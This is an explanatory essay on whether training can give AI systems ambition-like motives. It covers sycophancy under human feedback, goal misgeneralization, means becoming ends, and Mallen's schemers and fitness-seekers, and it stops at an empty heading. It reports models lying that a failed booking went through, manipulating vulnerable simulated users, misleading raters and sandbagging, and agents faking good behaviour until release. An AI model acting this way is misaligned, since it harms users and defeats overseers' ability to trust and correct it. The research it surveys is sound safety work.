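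A third route is self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss, so the reward is fully positional. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models on such games and found that the reasoning they learned carried over to other tasks. If reasoning transfers, a habit of undermining opponents might too, though beating an opponent at a board game involves no money or computing power. Some methods called self-play involve no such contest. *SPADE* (2026) describes one in which a model sets its own problems and earns reward for choosing ones it solves only some of the time.

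Training agents against one another seems to be uncommon but growing. In mid-2025, *SPIRAL* called self-play on games "largely unexplored" as a way to improve language models' reasoning. Later that year, Piche and colleagues wrote that developers train modern agents as if other agents were part of a fixed environment. By October 2026, *GameSmith* was using synthesized games to scale up zero-sum self-play. The published experiments mostly train small language models, and leading developers say little about whether they train their own agents against one another.

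## Training on human approval and the pursuit of prestige

A hunter can also gain prestige without holding anyone back, if other people choose to admire him. Their admiration needs explaining, because they give up time and favours. The anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argue in *The evolution of prestige* that admirers give these in exchange for knowledge. Natural selection favoured learners who could identify the most successful people and copy them. Copying someone well requires spending a lot of time with them, so learners also evolved a readiness to flatter the people they wanted to learn from. Newcomers who could not yet judge skill could start with the people everyone else deferred to.

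This explains why people admire others, but not why they want to be admired themselves. If admirers bring a skilled tracker help, food and allies, and these lead to more surviving children, selection will favour people who enjoy admiration and work to earn it. Prestigious Tsimane men have larger families, which fits this account.

A chatbot trained on human ratings also does better when people like what it does. But in Henrich and Gil-White's theory, learners flatter skilled people. A chatbot that flatters its users is behaving like the learner, so flattery alone is weak evidence that a model wants to be admired.

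### Turning choices into a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They can't compare enough answers to guide a whole training run, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley-Terry formula:

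P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The predicted split in raters' choices depends only on the gap between the two scores, and it is even when the scores are equal. Developers adjust the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices raters made. They then train the chatbot by policy gradient, with r as its reward.

Suppose that raters choose the more flattering of two equally useful answers 60% of the time. The odds are 3 to 2, so an accurate reward model scores the flattering answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Under the natural policy gradient described earlier, with a step size of 1, the odds of flattering then grow by half at each step. A chatbot that starts by flattering in 10% of its answers does so in more than half of them after six steps and in 90% after eleven. Training therefore pushes the chatbot towards flattering nearly always, even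 though the raters' preference was mild.

Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has weight β, training eventually multiplies the starting odds of flattering by 1.5^(1/β). With β at 0.2, the chatbot in the example ends up flattering in about 46% of its answers.

Raters can give an answer a high rating because it is useful, or because it seems useful and they lack the time or knowledge to find the fault. A model could also change the raters, so that they trust it more and rate its later answers more leniently. Of the three, this lasting influence over raters is the closest to prestige, but a policy gradient can select for it only if the later ratings count towards the reward for the earlier behaviour.

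### How much raters reward agreement

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

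To test whether human ratings encourage models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these comparisons to predict which answer the rater chose. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

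The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. In a test with 266 misconceptions, it scored a sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts for its high score under another reward model. The results are therefore better evidence about the answers heavy optimization might produce than about ordinary answers.

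Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate agreement with users who are wrong from agreement with users who are right. In Anthropic's dataset, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and in the rest the two answers were equally agreeable. Without those ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, almost the same as in the example above, but much of this was agreement with users who were right.

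Whether human approval rewards agreement also depends on the raters. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Raters in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with GRPO, using an AI judge in place of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy with a judge that rewarded it and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies rewarded for the chosen values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of their answers, compared with 36.9% for those rewarded for the opposites.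 The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10, as expected from selection with a small advantage. Values picked at random raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

Most sycophancy may arise before models are trained on human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each training stage, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a stage that rewarded checkable answers, one of the larger increases late in training.

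These three models learned preferences from fixed pairs of answers, though, and did not write new answers for a reward model to score. They therefore had less opportunity to learn which answers a reward model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased when Claude 2 was trained that way, but it was already sycophantic when the training began. Ratings seem to strengthen a tendency that models learn mostly from human text and example answers.

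### Checkers who can't tell right from wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval could make a model more convincing without making it more correct. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program.

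Training against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes raised people's approval of the story answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed their correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people's acceptance of its answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For wrong programs, acceptance rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and wrote tangled code that passed the few tests the students ran.

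In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind the story experiment. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and it never showed the reward model the story. They repeated the training with a newer model, gave the full stories to both that model and the reward model, and had the model do some reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people.

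The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it illustrates what happens when neither the model nor its judge can tell which answer is right. Answers then earn more reward for being persuasive but not for being correct. Developers can avoid this on story questions by supplying the story, though it would be harder to avoid on tasks that no available judge understands.

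### Learning which users to manipulate

A model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users, however, often reveal a good deal about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

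In one setting, the model acted as a therapist. Some simulated users were gullible or overly dependent on it, and rated it highly when it encouraged them to take drugs or commit violence. The others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful ideas, while still giving the rest sound advice. Tests for sycophancy that sampled its general behaviour didn't detect the change.

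In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure, and the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. The researchers then used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began steering people away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

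A third setting came closest to rewarding influence over the judge. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers programmed users who tried it to have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead, so its early messages raised its later ratings by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, and the conversations lasted only two turns. They also tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training.

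A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had felt that it was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

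OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made the changes all at once, the incident does not show how much the user ratings contributed to the sycophancy. It does confirm that a large developer has trained on such ratings and that its checks missed the problem.

### From pleasing people to prestige

In all these cases, training favoured pleasing or deceiving whoever gave the next rating. Prestige is useful because a reputation outlasts the encounter. A hunter who shares meat today may get help when he is injured next year, and people who never saw him hunt will treat him well because others do. But a model does not carry a rater's score into the next episode, and the next rater has no obligation to it.

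Suppose an assistant can spend part of a conversation winning a user's trust, which lowers its rating for that conversation by 0.1 but raises each later rating by 0.02. If every conversation is a separate episode, training discourages the effort. If the reward also includes the ratings from the next 30 conversations, the effort loses 0.1 and gains 0.6, so training favours it. A model can learn to build a reputation only if its effect on the user lasts and the later ratings count as reward for the earlier behaviour.

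Memory across sessions helps only with the first requirement. Users already remember how an assistant treated them, and memory lets the assistant use information about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question designed to invite sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When 32,000 tokens of technical conversation separated the profile from the question, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context. Information about the user can therefore make a model's flattery more effective, but it does not give the model an incentive that extends to the next session.

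A retention target could extend the model's horizon beyond a single conversation by rewarding it when the user came back the following week. Williams and colleagues point out that developers benefit commercially from optimizing for engagement. Efforts to reduce sycophancy might also lead developers to use longer-term rewards. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in the April update and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Rewarding a model for how users feel after a month would discourage flattery that they come to regret, but it would also reward the model for gaining lasting influence over them.

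Training an assistant on a simple count of returning users would reward it equally whatever their reasons for returning. They may return because its advice is good, because they are lonely and have come to depend on it, or because it holds their passwords, files and contacts and leaving would be a nuisance. The last case is closer to dominance than to prestige, since the user's loyalty is no longer freely given.

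A personal agent that served one person for months would have the most opportunity to build trust and gain permissions. But if developers trained it on short tasks and then fixed its weights, nothing it gained during those months would affect its reward. Training on relationships that long would be very slow with real users but much quicker with simulated ones, as it is with simulated businesses. If developers scored the agent on the simulated user's loyalty at the end, training would favour gaining influence early and using it later.

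Even then, the model would learn to keep one user coming back, which is narrower than seeking a high reputation among people in general. All copies of a chatbot also share one reputation, unlike hunters, who each have their own. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. One conversation among so many hardly changes what the public thinks of the product, so training that scores individual conversations gives the model almost no reward for improving the product's reputation. Reputation does affect which product users choose, but they choose among models that developers have already trained.

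The published experiments don't include a retention target or a relationship lasting months, so the argument that training produces prestige-seeking rests only on the incentive for it. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model with the same simulated users over many sessions, scoring one copy on each session separately and the other on the total. If the longer horizon matters, only the second copy should accept lower early ratings to build trust that it can use later.

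### Approval as a restraint

People who care what others think often behave better because of it. Steven Byrnes argues that the human brain has an innate reward for approval. People feel pleasure when friends or people they admire think well of what they are doing, and displeasure when those people think badly of it. Just imagining the reaction produces a fainter version of the same feeling, so a person can feel ashamed of an act that nobody will ever discover. Byrnes guesses that some people imagine such reactions thousands of times a day.

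Byrnes thinks the wish for approval explains much of the difference between people and the AI that some safety researchers fear. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes one camp that expects powerful AIs to be "power-seeking ruthless consequentialists", which would do whatever best achieved their goals. Another camp replies that humans and language models plainly can behave otherwise. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval helps explain why people are often helpful and deferential, and why they accept that their goals will change as they grow up. If training on ratings gave a model a similar wish, it might refuse to take power that would be useful to it, because people would object.

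Ratings restrain models when the people giving them are discerning. In Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, the model that encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves gave good advice to everyone else, because those other users rewarded good advice. But ratings, like the earlier penalty for gathering servers, deter only what the judge notices. If raters see everything, a model that avoids whatever people would object to earns the same ratings as one that avoids only the objectionable behaviour they are likely to discover. When users could not see that the booking tool had failed, training favoured lying to them. Tests for reward-seeking are meant to distinguish between these motives.

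A model can also keep expressing concern for users after it has lost its restraint. When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified encouraging harmful behaviour by saying it was for the user's own good. The researchers acknowledge that this reasoning may not show how the model reached its decision, but a developer still could not rely on kind words in it as a sign of good motives.

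Byrnes's account suggests two problems with using a reward for approval to restrain an AI, and he does not claim that such a reward would make it safe. First, he traces norm-following, credit-seeking, blame-avoidance, sycophancy and the wish for prestige in people to this same reward, so developers who built it into an AI might also make the AI want to be admired. Second, the restraint depends on whose approval counts. In Byrnes's example, 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds, and someone whose friends admire ruthlessness may become more ruthless to please them. An AI might likewise learn to care mainly about the approval of its developer, its user or whoever rates it most often, and these people will sometimes want it to harm others.

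A sufficiently good planner would not need a drive for approval. As Byrnes has pointed out, it could get every benefit of approval by behaving well when that was useful and ignoring people's opinions when it was not. Approval can restrain such an agent when no one is watching only if the agent wants it for its own sake.

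## How a means becomes an end in evolution and in reinforcement learning

An agent that rents servers to finish a job has an instrumental goal. If it still wants servers when no job needs them, it has something closer to human ambition. Many human desires seem to have turned from means into ends like this, over generations or within one person's life, and some learning algorithms have a similar mechanism.

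### Drives as stored shortcuts

No early human could have learned from experience that status leads to more children. In the earlier example, people with a taste for status raised 2.2 surviving children on average, and everyone else raised 2.0. If family sizes have a standard deviation of 2, an observer would have to compare the lives of about 1,600 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A person has only one life to learn from, and by the time he knows how many of his children have survived, he has already made most of his choices. Natural selection acts on many lives over many generations, so it can favour a tendency whose benefit nobody could have noticed.

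People can easily tell who is respected by seeing who gets a hearing and who gets help when injured. As long as respect usually led to surviving children, a person who simply enjoyed being respected would do nearly as well as one who could calculate the effect of each act on future births, and would decide much faster. A liking for full food stores or large herds would work the same way.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives food and love as examples of proxies, which are goals that stand in for another goal. It also cites work by the computer scientist Satinder Singh and colleagues, who noted that artificial agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward when they learn from a proxy for it. A proxy can give reward sooner and more often, which makes it easier to learn from.

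The drawback is that the desire for respect doesn't include the reason it evolved. When respect stops leading to more children, as it largely has in industrial societies, people enjoy it as much as before. Only selection over many more generations could weaken the desire.

### Mill's money and Allport's sailor

A specific taste for money is unlikely to have evolved, because coins have existed for only about 2,600 years. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described how people might acquire one. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and is valued only for what it can buy. But people come to associate it so closely with those things that they want it for itself. Mill observed that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires for what it buys fade. He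 thought power and fame attract people mainly because they help so much in getting other things, though he said they also bring some immediate pleasure, unlike money.

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) used the term functional autonomy for motives that persist after the needs they grew from are gone. One of his examples is a former sailor who came to love the sea while earning his living on it. The man is now a rich banker and no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. Allport concluded that the origin of a motive need not explain why it persists.

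It is hard to prove that a means has fully become an end. A miser may enjoy feeling safe, and a rich banker who keeps making money may enjoy being admired for it, so money could still be a means for both. It would be an end only if they still wanted it when it brought neither safety nor admiration. The same difficulty arises with AI agents, but researchers can change an agent's circumstances much more freely than a banker's.

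### How a key comes to carry value

One method in reinforcement learning passes value backwards from a reward to whatever came before it. In temporal-difference learning, the software keeps an estimate, V(s), of the discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards. Each time the agent moves from s to a new state s′ and receives a reward r, the software adjusts the estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

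The learning rate, α, sets the size of the adjustment, and γ is the discount factor. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than the old estimate.

Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and carry it to a chest. Opening the chest earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values develop like this:

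| | At the start | Holding the key | At the chest with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After many episodes | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The chest gains value in the first episode because the reward follows it directly, and the key gains value in the second because it leads to the chest, which now has value.

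Many methods use these estimates, which come from a network called the critic, to train a second network, the actor, which chooses actions. When the agent picks up the key in the fourth episode, the prediction error is 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.10, or about 0.30. This makes the actor more likely to pick up keys, even though the agent has not yet received any reward in that episode. In training, the key now works much as a small reward would, a little like money in Mill's example.

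The key's estimated value still depends on the chest while training continues. If researchers remove the chest, the estimate halves with every episode and drops from 0.90 to below 0.06 after four. If they freeze the weights before removing the chest, the estimate stays at 0.90 however often the key turns out to be useless, and the actor keeps any habit of collecting keys that it learned from that estimate.

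### Why a value estimate is not yet a desire

The critic predicts reward, but the agent may not pursue what the critic rates highly. Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and a coin's presence made no noticeable difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall, leaving the positions the critic valued most.

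Many methods for training language models, including GRPO, don't use a critic, but others still do. *T1*, the command-line agent, was trained with a critic whose learning rate was 30 times the actor's.

Training without a critic can still teach an agent to pick up keys, because attempts in which it picks one up succeed more often. With or without a critic, the training method alone doesn't show whether the agent picks up the key in order to open the chest.

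### When the reward pays for the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how a means can also become an end in the reward itself, when developers learn that reward from people's choices. Alice might choose vegetables over ice cream because she prefers the taste, or because she wants to stay healthy even though she dislikes vegetables. A reward model based on the first explanation will reward an assistant for serving her more vegetables, when she might prefer a healthier ice cream.

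Similarly, a rater who compares two half-finished attempts to run a business may prefer the one with more money in the bank, because the money will help later. A common way of training reward models assumes that such choices reflect only what each attempt has achieved so far, so the model learns to reward having money. Marklund and colleagues prove that if raters consider future prospects and compare single steps, the reward learned from enough data matches the value of each state, apart from a constant.

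Even a small mistake of this kind can greatly reduce the true reward an agent receives. In their example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of -1, and reaches a goal worth M before returning to the ordinary state. Suppose M is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the ordinary state at each step. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns a net 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward mistakenly assigns +1 to the intermediate state. Under the learned reward, completing rounds earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. An agent maximizing the learned reward would therefore stay there forever, losing 1 in true reward at every step.

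Treating a means as an end does so much damage because the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay at the means indefinitely. Money is similar, since an agent can hold it for any length of time. Scoring only the final result avoids this problem if the score measures what developers want. Rewarding progress along the way could bring the problem back.

### Agents that collected too many keys

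Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, but picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

The agents collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and collecting them took time. Some noticed the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Langosco and colleagues say the agents had learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. This had worked well in training, and keys gave the agents more frequent targets than opened chests did.

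Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how often training has to include cases where extra keys are useless. Most of their training mazes had three keys and ten chests, and the rest had ten keys and three chests. With ordinary training, agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the mazes had more keys than chests. When such mazes were rarer, they did little to correct the agents, because overcollecting in them barely lowered an agent's average score.

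Abdel Sadek and colleagues also gave agents more practice on mazes where they fell furthest short of the best possible score. When the best score was calculated exactly, the most advanced version of this method prevented overcollection even when the exceptions were very rare. But when the software estimated the best score from the agent's own results, one version did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely achieved high scores in the mazes with few chests, so the software underestimated how much better they could have done.

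An agent may also adjust only partly when a means stops being useful. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields gave protection but no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of a world without monsters. In 200-step tests, these agents collected somewhat fewer shields and more apples once the monsters were gone, but they did not shift as far as agents trained on 200-step episodes. The short episodes seem to have left them with too strong a preference for shields.

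These agents show that training can lead an agent to keep pursuing a useful means after it stops being useful. But they were all small networks that could not reason in words about what a key or a shield was for, and a language model might detect that the means was no longer useful.

### Language models with a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, a similar task. The model read a text map of a small grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its inefficient moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless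 key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their experiment shows that a model able to reason in words can still pursue something useless. It isn't evidence that reward turns a means into an end, because they had not trained the model on these grids.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language models would keep pursuing a temporary goal after they were supposed to drop it. They told the models to manage an investment fund so as to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it owned, but to maximize profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The models were then supposed to sell the polluting stocks and buy cleaner ones. All four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, departed further from the original goal after longer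 periods of profit-seeking, though to very different degrees.

A longer conversation gives a model more examples of its own profit-seeking to imitate, and Arike and colleagues found that models became more prone to copying patterns as the text grew longer. The weights never changed, so the models had not acquired a permanent desire for profit. These models are also fairly old, and newer ones may keep track of their instructions better.

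Training can also discourage agents from taking more than a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) defines in advance how much authority, such as access to files or tools, each task needs, and trains a small language model to stay within that limit. In a follow-up study with 400 tasks, the training reduced the rate of excess authority by 7 percentage points without reducing the model's abilities. Like Abdel Sadek's rarer mazes, this training teaches an agent that a means is not always worth having.

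### The case that reasons wither

In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith imagines an altruist with no interest in bricks. A trillionaire offers him billions of dollars, which he could give away, if he first stacks bricks in the desert for a million years. A machine attached to his brain makes him more likely to repeat whatever he does when he stacks better than expected, and less likely when he stacks worse. He could try to protect his values by stacking as well as possible, but Carlsmith thinks the altruist might well emerge loving the details of good brickwork and revolted by badly stacked bricks.

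The machine might change what he values because skill and values are hard to separate. A good stacker pays attention to bricks and feels that something is wrong when one is out of line. Such feelings may be partly skills and partly desires, so strengthening them could make him care about the stacking itself, even though he does the job for charity. His reasons for taking the job would not improve his stacking.

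Going over those reasons might even make him worse at it. Suppose that thinking about why a task matters takes up part of an agent's time and lowers its success rate from 60% to 59.5%. Under the natural policy gradient used earlier, with a step size of 1, an agent that does this in 90% of its attempts would do it in only 10% after about 880 steps. Because the difference in success is so small, chance could easily slow or reverse the change. If the reasoning did not lower the success rate, training would not select against it, though it might still fade as a side effect of other changes.

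By the withering argument, an agent can come to value whatever it practises, which need not be money or power. The stacker goes into the desert for the money and comes out loving bricks. A coding agent that practised in the same way might come to care about passing tests. It would come to care about money only if getting money was a large part of what it practised, as in simulated businesses.

If long training can turn a means into an end, it can also make the original end wither, and that end could be an ambition. Hubinger worries about agents that behave well in training so that they can pursue long-term goals after release. Carlsmith argues that such an agent has to do extra reasoning that others can skip, so training favors agents without it. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an animal rights activist works on a factory farm for decades so that he can donate his wages. He may grow hardened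 to the animals there and still donate, or he may stop caring altogether.

If acquisition did become an end, the desire for more might have no natural limit. Carlsmith describes a model that learns to collect gold coins and comes to want as many as possible over all time. During training, this goal could work as well as wanting coins only within the current episode, especially if the model didn't know that other episodes existed. Developers could offer the model more coins later in exchange for coins now, and train it to decline. But a model that understood the purpose of the offer might decline just to avoid being changed.

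### The case that a model can work it out afresh

Early humans needed built-in drives because they could not calculate what would lead to more descendants. A language model can often work out what its task requires. If it has to finish an analysis by noon and the work is going slowly, it can infer that a second server would help and that it will need the server only until noon. It can repeat this reasoning on the next task without needing a lasting desire for servers.

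Whether training favours this reasoning depends on how often the shortcut fails. In an earlier example, gathering resources raised an agent's success rate by 10 percentage points on tasks where they helped and lowered it by 5 on the others. Suppose that resources help on a share p of the tasks, and that checking whether they will help costs c. Always gathering changes the success rate by 0.10p − 0.05(1 − p), while checking first changes it by 0.10p − c. Checking is therefore better when

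c < 0.05(1 − p)

If resources help on half the tasks, checking whether they help is worthwhile as long as it lowers performance by less than 2.5 percentage points. If they help on 90% of tasks, checking must lower performance by less than half a point. In a business simulation where more money always means a higher score, the agent gains nothing by checking whether money is useful.

Carlsmith makes the same comparison more generally in *Clean vs messy goal-directedness*. Having to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning about means, while having to act quickly favours instinct and habit.

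An agent that can reason may still come to value a means as an end. A miser can explain what money is for and still want it for its own sake. But people begin life with drives that evolved long before money, and a love of money can build on those. Training does not necessarily give a model such drives. The case against stored drives therefore seems stronger for a model trained on many different tasks, but it is weaker for one that spends most of its training on tasks where the same resource is always useful.

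### Removing the usefulness of a resource

A model's account of its reasons cannot settle the question. Alparslan and colleagues, who tracked power-seeking answers through a model's training, caution that such answers don't establish a corresponding internal goal. A lack of such answers wouldn't rule out that goal either, because a model that had lost its reasons for wanting resources might say less about why it wanted them and still gather them.

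Psychologists face a similar problem with animals and use a test called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some, and let it press the lever again without delivering any food. A rat that was pressing to get the food presses less, while a rat that has formed a habit keeps pressing.

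The earlier suggestion to offer an AI agent resources that won't help applies the same idea. Suppose an agent trained on tasks where spare servers speed up the work is waiting for a person's reply while some servers are free. If it decides afresh what would help, it should leave them alone. The researchers would have to keep the weights fixed during the test, because further training could teach the agent to stop taking servers. They should also ask it beforehand how long the job would take with and without the servers. If it wrongly expected them to help, taking them would be a mistake about means rather than a sign of a drive.

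An agent that took the useless servers might only be following a habit, such as running a familiar command at the start of each job. Researchers could test this by changing how it obtains servers. An agent following a fixed routine would fail, but one that wanted servers would look for the new method. By this standard, Langosco's agents were doing more than repeating a routine, because every maze was different and they had to find a new route to each key. But nothing shows that they understood the extra keys were useless, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of a desire for keys than it would be in a model that could explain what keys are for.

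Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend comparing an altered model with an identical copy that did not have the experience being studied. Here, that comparison would show whether the training with servers caused the behaviour. They also distinguish changes that disappear in a new conversation from changes stored in the weights. The profit-seeking that Arike and colleagues observed should disappear when a new conversation begins without the earlier trades, whereas a drive learned in training would remain.

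## The kinds of motive that training can favour

A desire for spare servers is only one of the motives that could earn an agent a high score. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that training might also produce policies that seek influence in general. Organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth tend to expand their influence, so they can dominate a large system unless something holds them back. AI developers search through a huge number of policies and keep those that score well. A policy that understood its situation and wanted influence would score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain it.

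Christiano did not know how often this would happen. Many different goals give an agent a reason to seek influence, but few match what its developers intend. Training changes a model gradually, though, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any version is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. However, once a model was that sophisticated, a slightly stronger wish for influence might raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default.

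### From an action to influence after release

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), by Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers a more general way to compare motives. It treats a model's behaviour as the result of many cognitive patterns, computations inside the network that affect what it does. One pattern might lead a coding agent to read the error log, and another might lead it to guess what the tests check. On Mallen's account, a pattern gains influence over the model's actions to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training and release to keep it.

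A coding agent's actions determine how many tests pass and how highly a reward model rates the code. Those results set the reward, which determines how much the training update strengthens the patterns behind the actions. The patterns that are strong when training ends guide the agent after release, when its actions affect the world.

Mallen judges how fit a motive is by asking what an agent with that motive would do and whether doing it would strengthen the motive. Suppose an agent wants the training log to show a high reward. If it can edit the log without changing the reward that the update uses, it can get what it wants without strengthening the motive. If it can't edit the log, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged reward and the reward that the update uses, so training strengthens the motive.

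Several quite different motives can do well in this process.

| Motive | What the agent wants | Why it does well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The highest reward in the current episode | Training strengthens whatever earns reward |
| Deployment-seeking | To be the one doing the work after release | Scoring well helps it to last until release |
| A distant goal | Something that comes after release, such as more paperclips in the long run | It must last until release to pursue the goal |
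| A patchwork of habits | Many narrower things, such as passing tests or pleasing a reward model | Each habit pays on some of the tasks |

Mallen uses the term "fitness-seekers" for agents that seek reward or deployment, because they want something at or near the point in the chain where selection happens. He calls agents "schemers" if they have a distant goal.

The agent with a distant goal comes closest to human ambition. Its goal is lasting and often open-ended, and long-term power would help it achieve almost any such goal. A deployment-seeker also resembles an ambitious person, because it wants influence for its own sake. But in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen expects such an agent to care about influence mainly over the period in which selection acts on it, which might be a single deployment rather than decades.

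Human ambition seems to have started as one desire among many. An AI model's mix of desires could likewise include a lasting desire for money or influence if enough of its training tasks rewarded acquiring them.

### Why reward does not settle the matter

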